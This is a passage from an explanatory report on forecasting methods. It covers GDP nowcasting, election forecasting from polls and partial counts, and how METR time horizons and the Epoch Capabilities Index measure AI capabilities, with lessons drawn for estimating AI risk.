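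They found the same pattern in US data. The group of releases that improved the nowcast most consisted of the Philadelphia Fed survey and some housing figures. Industrial production, a direct measure of output, did not reduce the error further once the model had the earlier releases. The test imitated publication delays but used data as they stood in March 2005, which already included later corrections. Bańbura and colleagues used the data as available at the time of each nowcast and also found that a model without surveys was less accurate.

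Late data can still matter if they are surprising enough. In the nowcast for the last quarter of 2008, just after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the largest single revision came from September's industrial production figures, published in mid-October.

The fastest data are not always the most useful. Share prices and interest rates arrive every day, and during the same quarter they moved the nowcast noticeably in both directions. Yet daily data accounted for only 8% of the fall in the model's uncertainty. Bańbura and colleagues note that another team, using more financial series and a different method, did find a sizeable benefit.

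### How accurate nowcasts are

Nowcasts are poor early in a quarter. In Giannone and colleagues' test on 1995–2004, the model did worse than assuming constant growth until it included the employment report published in the quarter's second month. After that, errors fell as more data came in. For later quarters, including the very next one, neither the model nor the professional forecasters they compared it with beat the constant-growth assumption.

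Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the current Staff Nowcast would have shown each week since 2006. They report mean squared errors against the first official figure. The table gives the square roots, in percentage points of annualised growth (the rate if the quarter's growth continued for a year).

| Period | Two months before the official figure | One month before | The day before |
|---|---|---|---|
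| Mid-2006 to 2019 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Late 2020 to early 2023 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, the error fell by about 25% over the last two months. Afterwards, it was about twice as large and barely fell. The second row covers only ten quarters, though, and one of them, the first quarter of 2022, contributed nearly 40% of the final squared error. The reconstructed nowcast for that quarter was 4.1%, and the official figure was −1.4%.

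The Atlanta Fed's model, GDPNow, instead estimates 13 components of GDP separately and adds them up, using a dynamic factor model only to fill in missing monthly data. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page gives an average absolute error of 0.77 points for final nowcasts from mid-2011 to mid-2025, and a root-mean-squared error of 1.17. The bank finds no compelling evidence that the model beats professional forecasters.

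GDPNow was also wrong about the first quarter of 2022, with a final nowcast of 0.4%, but the breakdown into components made the error easier to interpret. Higgins and McTier traced most of it to net exports in *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic* (2022). The model's estimate of private domestic demand was off by only 0.3 percentage points, and private domestic demand predicts the next quarter's GDP growth better than current GDP growth does.

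### News and noise in revisions

The first official figure for GDP growth is itself an estimate. In normal quarters since 1980, the second release has moved that estimate up or down by an average of 0.47 percentage points, and the third by another 0.25, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Do Government Shutdowns Affect Subsequent Data Revisions?* (2026). Revisions can be much larger in a crisis. The first figure for the last quarter of 2008 was −3.8%, and the third was −6.3%.

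In a 1986 study of US output data, the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro distinguished two kinds of revision. If the first figure is the best possible forecast of the final one, revisions contain only news, meaning information that arrived after the first figure came out. If the first figure is the true value plus measurement error, or noise, revisions remove the noise. They concluded that the revisions they studied were mostly news.

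How far a forecaster should move toward the first official figure depends on whether later revisions add news or remove noise. Suppose the forecaster expected growth of 2% and the first figure is 4%. If revisions are pure news, and the statistical office knew everything the forecaster knew, the best estimate of the final figure is 4%. If revisions remove noise, and the measurement error has the same variance as the forecaster's error, the best estimate is 3%, halfway between the forecast and the official figure.

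Economists can tell which case applies from past revisions. News revisions average zero whatever the first figure was, as the previous section described for rational forecasts. Noise revisions are predictable, because unusually high first figures tend to be revised down and unusually low ones up. The final series varies more than the first figures if the revisions are news, and less if they are noise.

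Revisions also make nowcasts harder to score. Before the pandemic, the final Staff Nowcast had a mean squared error of 1.3 against the first official figure but 2.1 against the third. A nowcaster therefore has to decide in advance which release of the figure to predict.

### The pandemic

The New York Fed launched the Staff Nowcast in April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021 because extreme pandemic data had made the model too hard to estimate. It returned in September 2023 with several changes, described on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. The model now allows the size of typical shocks to vary over time, can treat an extreme figure as a one-off, and has a separate "COVID" factor that operates only from March to September 2020.

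The new model produced erratic estimates when run on data for the second quarter of 2020. Its nowcast of annual output growth was −2.2% at the start of April and −16.4% two weeks later. In early May, when the April employment figures came out, it fell to −143.1%, which is impossible because output cannot fall by more than 100%. The next update raised it to −105.4%, partly because a survey of New York manufacturers came in above the model's prediction. The final nowcast was −36.6%, and the first official figure was −32.9%.

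Almuzara and colleagues consider this a good performance, and the final number was fairly close. But by the end of the quarter, the range that should have contained the official figure with 68% probability was only 2.8 points wide, and the nowcast missed by 3.7 points. For the third quarter, the range was 2.7 points wide and the nowcast missed by 8.2. Both ranges were far too narrow. The model's designers also already knew that the disruption would need its own factor and when to switch that factor off, which nobody knew in April 2020.

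The pandemic's economic swings in 2020 distorted GDPNow's equations for government spending so badly that some new data made its forecasts worse in 2021. The Atlanta Fed adjusted the model at the start of 2022. GDPNow's average absolute error rose from about 0.5 points in the five and a half years before the pandemic to 1.9 in the two years after. Professional forecasters' error rose almost as much, from about 0.5 to 1.7, so human judgement did not solve the problem either.

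### The 2025 shutdown

From 1 October to 12 November 2025, a funding dispute closed much of the US government, and agencies stopped collecting and publishing data. Some releases came out late, and others, including the jobs and consumer price reports for October, will never be published. Interviewers for the jobs report ask people about one particular week, usually in the week that follows. Econbrowser's blog post *What Releases Have We Missed?*, written during the shutdown, raised the possibility that the October survey was lost for this reason.

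The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, had planned to publish its first third-quarter figure on 30 October. It cancelled that estimate and issued two for the quarter instead of the usual three (BEA, 2025). Nowcasters had to work with an unusually ragged edge for almost two extra months. The Atlanta Fed decided to skip an update if no monthly data had come out since the last one (investingLive, 2025).

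Estimates of US GDP growth for the third quarter of 2025 differed widely. On 31 October the Staff Nowcast stood at 2.35%, with a 50% range of 1.32% to 3.41%, according to Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release*. GDPNow gave 4.0% on 6 November, while Bank of America's estimate stayed at 2.8% for lack of data, according to Calculated Risk's *Q3 GDP Tracking* (2025). The official figure, published on 23 December, was 4.3%, higher than all but one of the forecasts in a Bloomberg survey, according to *US Economy Grows at Fastest Pace in Years With 4.3% GDP Gain* (2025). GDPNow came closest of the three, but one quarter is far too little to rank them. The official figure fell outside the Staff Nowcast's range, but that should happen half the time with a 50% range.

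A shutdown may also affect later figures. The St. Louis Fed found that, for the quarter after earlier shutdowns, first revisions were slightly larger than usual (0.52 points against 0.47) and second revisions were clearly larger (0.45 against 0.25). Its economists caution that the shutdowns may have changed the economy itself in ways early estimates tend to miss.

### Language models as nowcasters

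Language models are hard to test on old economic data because they may have memorised the answers. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a live test. For six months, four language models with web search produced hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators, stopping at each official release. When the researchers let a model continue for another five days, its estimates jumped to the published number, which shows how easily access to published figures could distort a test on past data.

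The best model, GPT-5, tied with the median forecast of the economists Bloomberg surveys. The main score measures how well a model's differences from that median would have predicted the market's reaction in the minutes around the release, given the historical effect of each indicator's surprises on share prices. A tie is a little ambiguous, because a model that copied the median would get the same score. The researchers ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it.

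Results varied widely between indicators. All four language models date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the tie probably understates what language models can do now. Other kinds of machine learning may also improve on the factor model. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) reports nowcast errors for Singapore's GDP that were typically 40% to 60% lower than those of benchmarks that included a factor model.

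### Applying the method to AI risk

The most useful habit to borrow is writing down an expected figure before each release. Suppose the record on a hacking benchmark is 50%, and a forecaster expects the next model to score 70%. If it scores 72%, the record rises by 22 points, but the forecaster should react only to the two points that were unexpected. If it scores 60%, it still sets a record, but the forecaster has reason to lower the estimate of how fast the capability is growing.

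Economists' way of handling missing data also works for AI risk. In December a forecaster may have benchmark results for November, usage surveys from the summer and an incident record that is reasonably complete only up to the previous year. The forecaster doesn't have to wait until all three cover the same month, or assume that use and harm haven't changed since the last figures. A common factor is also a natural way to combine overlapping measurements, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar idea to merge many benchmarks into one number.

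The weights are much harder to transfer to AI risk. An economist can learn to give a series a weight of 0.8 because the government publishes GDP four times a year, and each figure shows how wrong the last nowcast was, but there is no such series for AI catastrophes. A forecaster who multiplies a benchmark surprise by 0.8 to get a change in catastrophic risk has made up the 0.8, and no later data will correct it in time. The GDP weights failed when the economy changed abruptly in 2020, even though they were based on decades of data, and AI systems change substantially every few months.

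Giving missing data zero weight is right only if the release date does not depend on the result. AI companies can often choose when to publish, so the previous section's reasoning about silence applies to them instead. First counts of incidents also differ from first GDP figures, because late reports mostly raise the incident counts. Since these revisions are partly predictable, a forecaster should correct for the expected change before calculating any surprise.

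Forecasters can still use the full method on quantities that somebody will eventually publish, such as the share of companies using AI agents next spring, or the number of incidents from this March that a database will list a year from now. They would soon have a record of errors from these nowcasts, which they could use to improve the weights. Getting from those quantities to the probability of a catastrophe would still depend on judgement, and forecasters should state that step separately so that the measured part of the estimate does not make it look more precise than it is.

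## How election forecasters combine polls, fundamentals and partial counts

Forecasters of US presidential elections can check their forecasts against a result only once every four years, whereas economists can check their nowcasts against a new GDP figure every quarter. Until the election, forecasters have only indirect evidence. Months ahead, the state of the economy and the president's popularity can be better guides than opinion polls. The polls become more informative in the last weeks, and on election night forecasters get a partial count, which starts with the places that count fastest.

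### A prior that gives way to the polls

Political scientists use "fundamentals" to mean the economic and political conditions that help predict elections. One well-known model predicts the vote for the president's party from economic growth in the second quarter, the president's approval rating in June, and whether the party has held office for two or more terms. For 2008, it predicted that Barack Obama would win 54.3% of the two-party vote (the votes for the two main candidates), and he won 53.7%. Other forecasts that year ranged from a 72% chance that Obama would win to an 83% chance that John McCain would. A forecast based only on fundamentals also can't account for later events in the campaign.

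Linzer (2013), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, used the fundamentals as a prior and updated it with polls. Simplified, the model has three parts:

support on Election Day = fundamentals forecast + error

support today = support tomorrow + small random change

poll result = support on the day of the poll + sampling error

Support is a hidden state, like the failure rate of AI agents in the earlier example, but here the random changes run backwards from Election Day, because the forecaster has a prior for where support will end up but not for the path it will take. Linzer splits support into a trend for each state and a national campaign effect. The national effect must return to zero by Election Day, so a bounce after a party convention fades out of the forecast. It also helps with states that have few polls, such as Indiana, which pollsters surveyed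 only six times between May and August 2008. Indiana's early trend therefore came largely from the other 49 states.

For a single race, the weight on the polls is:

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + days left × variance of one day's change + variance of the polls' error)

Suppose the fundamentals point to 52%, with a variance of 9, and the polls average 49%, with an error variance of 2. Each day's change has a variance of 0.16. (These numbers are invented.)

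| Days left | Weight on the polls | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 51.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 50.2% |
| 0 | 82% | 49.5% |

The forecast falls even though the poll average stays at 49%. This is consistent with the rule that the average revision is zero, because the forecaster had expected the polls to drift up towards 52% and their failure to do so is a small surprise. In *A Dynamic Forecast*, Lindsay and Allen (2024) instead estimated the weights from polls taken at similar points in past campaigns, and also found that polls deserve more weight as the election gets closer.

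Linzer tested the model on the 2008 campaign. Forecasts from fundamentals alone missed the state results by an average of 3.4 points early in the year and 2.6 points by late summer. With all the polls up to Election Day, the average miss was 1.4 points, and the model had the wrong winner only in Indiana. Most of the improvement came in the last six weeks. Polls from four months before the vote had reduced the error by 0.3 points.

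However, *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025) notes that 2008 was an easy test because polling errors were low that year. Even so, by the end of the campaign fewer than 80% of the state results fell inside the model's 90% intervals.

### Pollster lean and errors shared across states

A pollster's lean, or "house effect", is a firm's tendency to report more support for one party than other firms do at the same time. Linzer did not correct for it, because half the firms had published two state polls or fewer. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) added a correction to their forecast for *The Economist*, described in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*. They also adjusted for whether a poll was conducted by telephone or online, whether it covered likely voters or all adults, and whether the pollster had balanced the sample by party.

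If a firm's polls run two points more Democratic than other polls of the same state in the same week, the model subtracts part of the difference. It subtracts less when the firm has published few polls, because chance could explain more of the gap. This adjustment only corrects a firm's lean relative to other firms, so it can't remove an error they all share, such as overstating the Democrats by two points.

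The *Economist* model therefore also has error terms for each state, which are correlated across states. If polls in Michigan overstate one candidate's support, polls in Wisconsin probably do too. Suppose a candidate needs to win three states and has a 20% chance in each. The chance of winning all three is 0.8% if the errors are independent and 20% if the states always move together.

Some of these settings still depend on judgement. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2025) tested how much they affect the model's forecasts for the 2016 race as it stood 90 days before the vote. Changing the confidence in the fundamentals clearly changed the forecasts, while changing the assumed speed of opinion drift had mixed effects. Adding a hypothetical poll of 200 people in Pennsylvania had a noticeable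 effect, even though the state already had many polls.

### Swings that came from who answered

After the first presidential debate of 2012, on 3 October, Obama's lead over Mitt Romney disappeared in the polls. In Pew's polls, he went from nine points ahead in mid-September to a tie. But the share of respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, and the share who said they had voted for McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, or a different mix of people was answering the polls.

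A change in who answers polls can easily produce a swing of this size. Suppose voters are evenly split and 10% of each side respond. If one side's response rate drops to 8%, its share of respondents falls from 50% to 44%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Separate samples cannot distinguish the two explanations, so *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) followed the same people over time. The researchers ran daily surveys on the Xbox gaming platform for the last 45 days of the campaign. They analysed 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate and who together completed 336,805 interviews. The panel was far from typical of voters, as 93% were men and two thirds were under 30.

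To correct for this, the researchers divided the electorate into 6,528 groups by sex, age, race, education and state. They estimated support for Obama in each group with a regression that used data from similar groups to improve the estimates for small ones, then weighted the groups by their size in the 2008 electorate. Obama's estimated support still fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in the media polls. The researchers then also corrected for party, ideology and 2008 vote, which respondents had reported when they joined the panel. The drop shrank to between two and three points, and Obama kept a lead throughout.

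The most direct check used 12,425 members of the same panel who answered both the week before and the week after the debate. After weighting, only 0.5% had switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% had switched the other way. A separate panel run by the research organisation RAND, which paid its members and had a response rate of about 80%, also showed much smaller swings than Pew. So some of the swing was real, but most of it came from Democrats who had stopped answering.

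According to *Mark Palko, Doug Rivers, and Nate Silver scooped us!* (2022), Mark Palko suggested in 2012 that a candidate's rise in the polls could make their supporters happier and more willing to respond, which would push the candidate's numbers up further.

### Total error and the stated margin

A poll's stated margin of error usually covers only the chance differences between a random sample and the population. For 800 respondents, it is about 3.5 points either way. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. Errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, in points of the two-party vote.

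| Race | Error expected from sampling | Actual error | Results inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 2.0 | 3.7 | 73% |
| Governor | 2.1 | 3.9 | 74% |
| President, by state | 2.0 | 2.5 | 88% |

Overall, the error was 3.5 points, about twice what the stated margins imply. Late changes of mind can't explain much of this, because polls from a month before the vote were about as accurate as those from the last week. But doubling the margin is not a general rule, because bias does not shrink as samples grow, so a huge online poll can have a tiny stated margin and a large error. In the comments under *Survey Statistics* (2026), Gelman, who co-wrote the paper, agreed with a reader who had made this point about bias.

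Polls of the same race also tended to miss in the same direction. The average shared error was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governors' races and 1.2 in presidential races. Pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people, and they make similar guesses about who will vote.

As with the audits that shared a faulty logging tool, averaging more polls reduces only the independent part of the error:

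variance of the average's error = shared variance + independent variance / number of polls

Suppose a single poll has a typical error of 3.5 points, and the error shared by all polls is typically 2 points. The total variance is then 12.25, of which 4 is shared and 8.25 is independent. Averaging ten polls cuts the typical error to 2.2 points and averaging a hundred cuts it to 2.02, but no number of polls can cut it below 2. A forecaster who treated the hundred polls as independent would estimate the typical error of their average at 0.35 points.

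The 2024 *Economist* model allowed for this by including an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the average national polling bias, even on Election Day, as Gelman explained in a comment under Gelman, Goodrich and Han's *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024). With a shared error of that size, the weight on the polls in the earlier example could not exceed 59% (9 / (9 + 6.25)), however many polls came out.

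### Three presidential elections

*Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a report by AAPOR, the US association of pollsters and survey researchers, gives the average error in the Democrats' lead across all offices. An error in the lead is about twice the error in a candidate's share, so these figures are not directly comparable with those above.

| Year | Average error in the Democratic lead (points) |
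|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.1 |
| 2018 | +0.1 |
| 2020 | +4.6 |
| 2022 | −0.6 |
| 2024 | +2.7 |

On the day before the 2016 election, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Donald Trump beat the popular-vote forecasts by only about two points, but the errors were in the same direction in many states, and he won nearly all the important ones. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of that year's unusually high bias to undecided voters.

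Many more pollsters weighted their samples by education after 2016, according to AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy*, but the polls did worse in 2020. The error in the national popular vote that year was the highest in 40 years, according to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022). Biden's lead was larger than the error, and VOA reported that all 66 surveys from the last two weeks had the right winner. According to Campbell, a historian of polling failures, the task force suspected that some Republicans had been less willing to be interviewed, but it could not establish the cause from the available data.

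In 2024, polls in competitive states missed the lead by an average of 2.9 points, the smallest state-level error in at least 25 years, according to 538's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* (2024). They still overestimated the Democrats. A week before the vote, 538 had shown how much an error shared across states could matter, in an analysis quoted in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025). Polls had the candidates within four points of each other in seven swing states. If the polling error of 2020 was repeated, Trump would win all seven and 312 electoral votes, while a four-point error in the other direction would give Kamala Harris all seven and 319. Trump went on to win all seven states and 312 electoral votes.

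The 538 model gave polling errors a 50% chance of going in either direction, even though polls had underestimated Trump in the two previous elections. Gelman, Goodrich and Han note that polling biases within a state tend to persist from one election to the next. They left this out of the *Economist* model because pollsters try to correct their mistakes, but admitted that they might be discarding information. Polls have rarely erred in the same direction for more than two presidential elections in a row, which gives their choice some support. A modest lean towards Trump would have been defensible, but the third miss in the same direction, in 2024, doesn't settle whether the 538 model should have had one, because three elections in a row would have errors in the same direction a quarter of the time even if both directions were equally likely each time.

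### Estimating a result from a partial count

On election night, forecasters have real votes, but the first ones counted are not a random sample. Small rural areas often finish counting before large cities, and some states count postal ballots late. In Pennsylvania in 2020, Trump led by more than half a million votes on election night, but Biden won the state once officials had counted the postal ballots.

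A good model therefore compares each area with its own expected result, based on past elections and the pre-election forecast. Suppose Adams is running against Brown in a state with three areas:

| Area | Expected voters | Expected share for Adams | Share in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 200,000 | 38% | 41% |
| Suburbs | 200,000 | 47% | 49% |
| City | 600,000 | 53% | Nothing counted yet |

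The forecast had Adams narrowly losing with 48.8% of the vote. With the rural and suburban votes counted, she has 180,000 of 400,000 votes, or 45%, so the raw count points to a comfortable win for Brown. But Adams is three points above expectations in the rural area and two points above in the suburbs. If she also beats expectations by 2.5 points in the city, she will get 55.5% there and 51.3% statewide.

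Surprises in one kind of area don't carry over fully to another. If past elections suggest that the city moves by only 60% as much, Adams is heading for 54.5% there and 50.7% overall. She needs 53.3% in the city to win. If the city estimate has a typical error of two points, her chance of winning is about 72%, assuming normally distributed errors. Even with 54.5% in the city, she loses if fewer than about 444,000 people vote there.

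The model also has to compare the votes counted so far in each area with the result expected for that type of ballot. If the city reports its postal ballots first, they should be compared with the expected result for postal ballots. That was hard to estimate in 2020 because the pandemic had changed who voted by post.

### Similar problems in evidence about AI

A survey of AI users can produce a false swing in the same way the 2012 polls did. Suppose a company asks its users every month whether its chatbot has given them harmful advice. After a widely reported accident, people with complaints may be more likely to answer, so the reported rate rises even if the chatbot is as safe as before. (Press attention has a similar effect on incident counts.) The company could instead question the same people each month and weight the answers by opinions recorded before the accident.

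Related tests can share a bias, just as polls can. If one testing organisation consistently scores models higher than others do, forecasters can correct for its lean. But if all the organisations use short tasks with clear instructions, their scores may all overstate how well AI agents handle long, messy work. Comparing the tests would not reveal this, so forecasters have to allow for a shared error and look for evidence from actual use.

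Early reports about a new model resemble the first counties on election night. Suppose most of them come from software developers, who report 20 serious failures per million tasks in the first month, down from 30 in the previous model's first month. If the previous model eventually averaged 10 across all users, and other users see the same one-third improvement, the new model will average about 7. Comparing the developers' early rate of 20 with the previous model's overall average of 10 would make the new model look twice as dangerous.

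Election forecasters can estimate the size of the shared error because elections recur and produce a clear result. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared polls with 608 election results. Even so, forecasters are unsure what to expect next time, because the polls missed in the same direction in three presidential elections. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, just as there is none for setting the weights of a nowcast. Errors in estimates of milder outcomes, such as how often agents damage customers' files, can give a starting point. But an estimate of catastrophic risk probably needs a wider allowance for error, because it also depends on conditions that none of those outcomes have tested.

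## Benchmarks and capability tests

Test scores are usually the first public evidence about a new AI model, but a score on its own is hard to interpret. A model that gets 60% on one benchmark may be weaker than a model that gets 30% on a harder one, and a test that every model fails this year may be too easy next year. Researchers have two main ways of putting many tests on one scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human takes to complete it. The research organisation Epoch AI infers difficulty from models' scores.

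### How METR computes a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. (If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) For the rest, METR uses estimates.

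An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. METR (2026) set out the formula in a March post about its modelling choices. Written with odds, it is:

odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)^slope

When the task is as long as the 50% horizon, the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so:

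80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/slope)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and it completes one in five eight-hour tasks. With the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.5, its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and its 80% horizon is only seven and a half minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who had never seen the project, so an employee who knows the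 code would probably be faster.

Even this fast evidence has a delay. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models altogether.

### The current trend and the revised past

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on test tasks is slow and expensive.

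METR has also changed its figures for old models. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The models were the same, but their 50% horizons (in minutes) moved:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
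| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

In version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon estimates, the figures for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would mean that version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

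A forecaster who mixes figures from the two versions can make a serious error. Within version 1.1, Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's. Comparing Opus 4.5's new figure with GPT-5's old one gives a ratio of 2.3, which looks like a big surprise but comes mostly from the new tasks. To judge how surprising a new result is, the forecaster needs an expected figure from the same version.

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made all its curves too shallow, which lowered the 50% horizons of some recent models by up to 20%. The estimates remain sensitive to the statistical method. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Under the formula, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures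 there flatten the curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than these statistical issues, often a factor of two in either direction.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but never moved the doubling time by more than 10%. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and this possible bias, which remains untested, could change the doubling time too.

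Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

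### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR has to run its own tasks on every model it compares. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines existing scores from 41 benchmarks, most of which any given model has never taken. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one unknown capability, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty and slope:

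log-odds of the score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

where log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians call this a latent-trait model, because nobody observes the capability directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index.

An example with invented scores, and a slope of 1 for both tests, shows how the method joins two benchmarks. Model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 90%. On a hard test, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%. B's odds on the easy test are nine times A's, a lead of 2.2 units of log-odds. C's odds on the hard test are nine times B's, a lead of another 2.2. C is therefore 4.4 units more capable than A, though they never took the same test, and its predicted score on the easy test is about 99%. If B had not taken both tests, there would be no way to place A and C on the same scale.

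The ECI handles missing scores differently from the dynamic factor model that economists use for GDP, in which last month's factor helps to estimate this month's. In the ECI's basic equation, each AI model has its own capability, estimated from the benchmark scores available for that model, and nothing carries over from the previous release. A model with only two scores will therefore have a very uncertain index, however much is known about its predecessor.

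As with nowcasts, ignoring the gaps is safe only if whether a score is missing does not depend on what it would have been. For AI models, whether this holds depends on who chose the tests and when. Epoch AI gives priority to the most advanced models, so smaller ones have more gaps. This does little harm if Epoch AI picks the models by their earlier scores, which are already in the data. But a company that sees its results before deciding which to publish can bias the index. If a model gets 50%, 55%, 60% and 75% on four equally hard tests and the company publishes only the best two, the average rises from 60% to 67.5%. The index rises too, because the formula cannot correct for this selection.

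A single number also hides differences between skills. A model that is average overall may be unusually good at hacking, so someone estimating the risk of cyberattacks should give the hacking scores much more weight than the index.

### Equal gains that look unequal

The logistic curve behind both measures explains why steady progress often looks sudden. Take a model that goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark, and another that goes from 50% to 67%:

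from 2% to 4%: odds rise from 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.04/0.96 = 0.0417, a factor of 2.04

from 50% to 67%: odds rise from 0.50/0.50 = 1 to 0.67/0.33 = 2.03, a factor of 2.03

The first gain is 2 percentage points and the second is 17, but both are 0.71 in log-odds, so they count as equal progress on the ECI's scale. A gain from 96% to 98% would also count as the same amount of progress.

If a model starts with a score of 2% and its odds of success double six times, its score rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and then 57%. With a slope of 1 in METR's formula, the odds double each time the model's time horizon doubles. If that takes 3.6 months, the score gains six points in the first seven months and 32 in the last seven. Someone who watched only the percentages might dismiss the early rise and then be shocked by the later one, even though the horizon kept doubling at the same rate.

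Low scores are also noisy. The difference between scores of 2% and 4% could easily be luck on a test with 100 questions, but probably isn't on one with 1,000.

Equal steps in log-odds can add very different amounts of risk. If an attacker has one attempt, an increase in the success rate from 50% to 67% adds far more risk than an increase from 2% to 4%. With 50 independent attempts, the increase from 2% to 4% raises the chance of at least one success from 64% to 87%, while the increase from 50% to 67% adds almost nothing because success is already practically certain. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a few more attempts at those tasks would probably have failed too.

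### Crossing a threshold unnoticed

Companies and governments often want to know when a model crosses a capability threshold. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how long testers on a limited budget would take to notice such a crossing. The threshold was a 50% horizon of 2^20 seconds, which is about 12 days around the clock or seven 40-hour working weeks.

The simulation starts from METR's early data. A new AI system appears every three months from 2025 to 2030, and the systems' horizons double every seven months. Each system's chance of success on a task follows a logistic curve with a fixed slope, the average of the slopes in the data. A test costs about twice as much when the task takes a human twice as long. A full evaluation covers tasks the system would complete between 10% and 90% of the time. When the budget is too small, the testers drop the hardest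 tasks first. Bova then drew tasks at random, let the simulated system attempt them, and repeated this many times to see how often the testers' estimate reached the threshold.

He compared METR's logistic curve with a weighted score, which adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty and gives harder levels more weight. The weighted score imitates the usual practice of declaring a capability dangerous once a model solves a given share of the tasks. The logistic estimator's detection rate rose sharply at the threshold, even with large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. As the budget shrank, it detected the crossing late and, increasingly often, never detected it.

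A small invented example shows why. Suppose the test has levels 18, 20 and 22, where level 20 means tasks of 2^20 seconds and each level's number is also its weight. With a slope of 1, a system at the threshold succeeds on 80%, 50% and 20% of the tasks at those levels, so its weighted score is 0.8 × 18 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 22 = 28.8. The testers set their alarm at that score. If they can't afford to run level 22, the same system scores only 24.4, and its horizon has to grow by another 84% before the alarm goes off, which takes about six months at Bova's doubling time. If they also drop level 20, the maximum score is 18, so the alarm never goes off. The logistic estimator can still infer the horizon from the 80% success rate at level 18.

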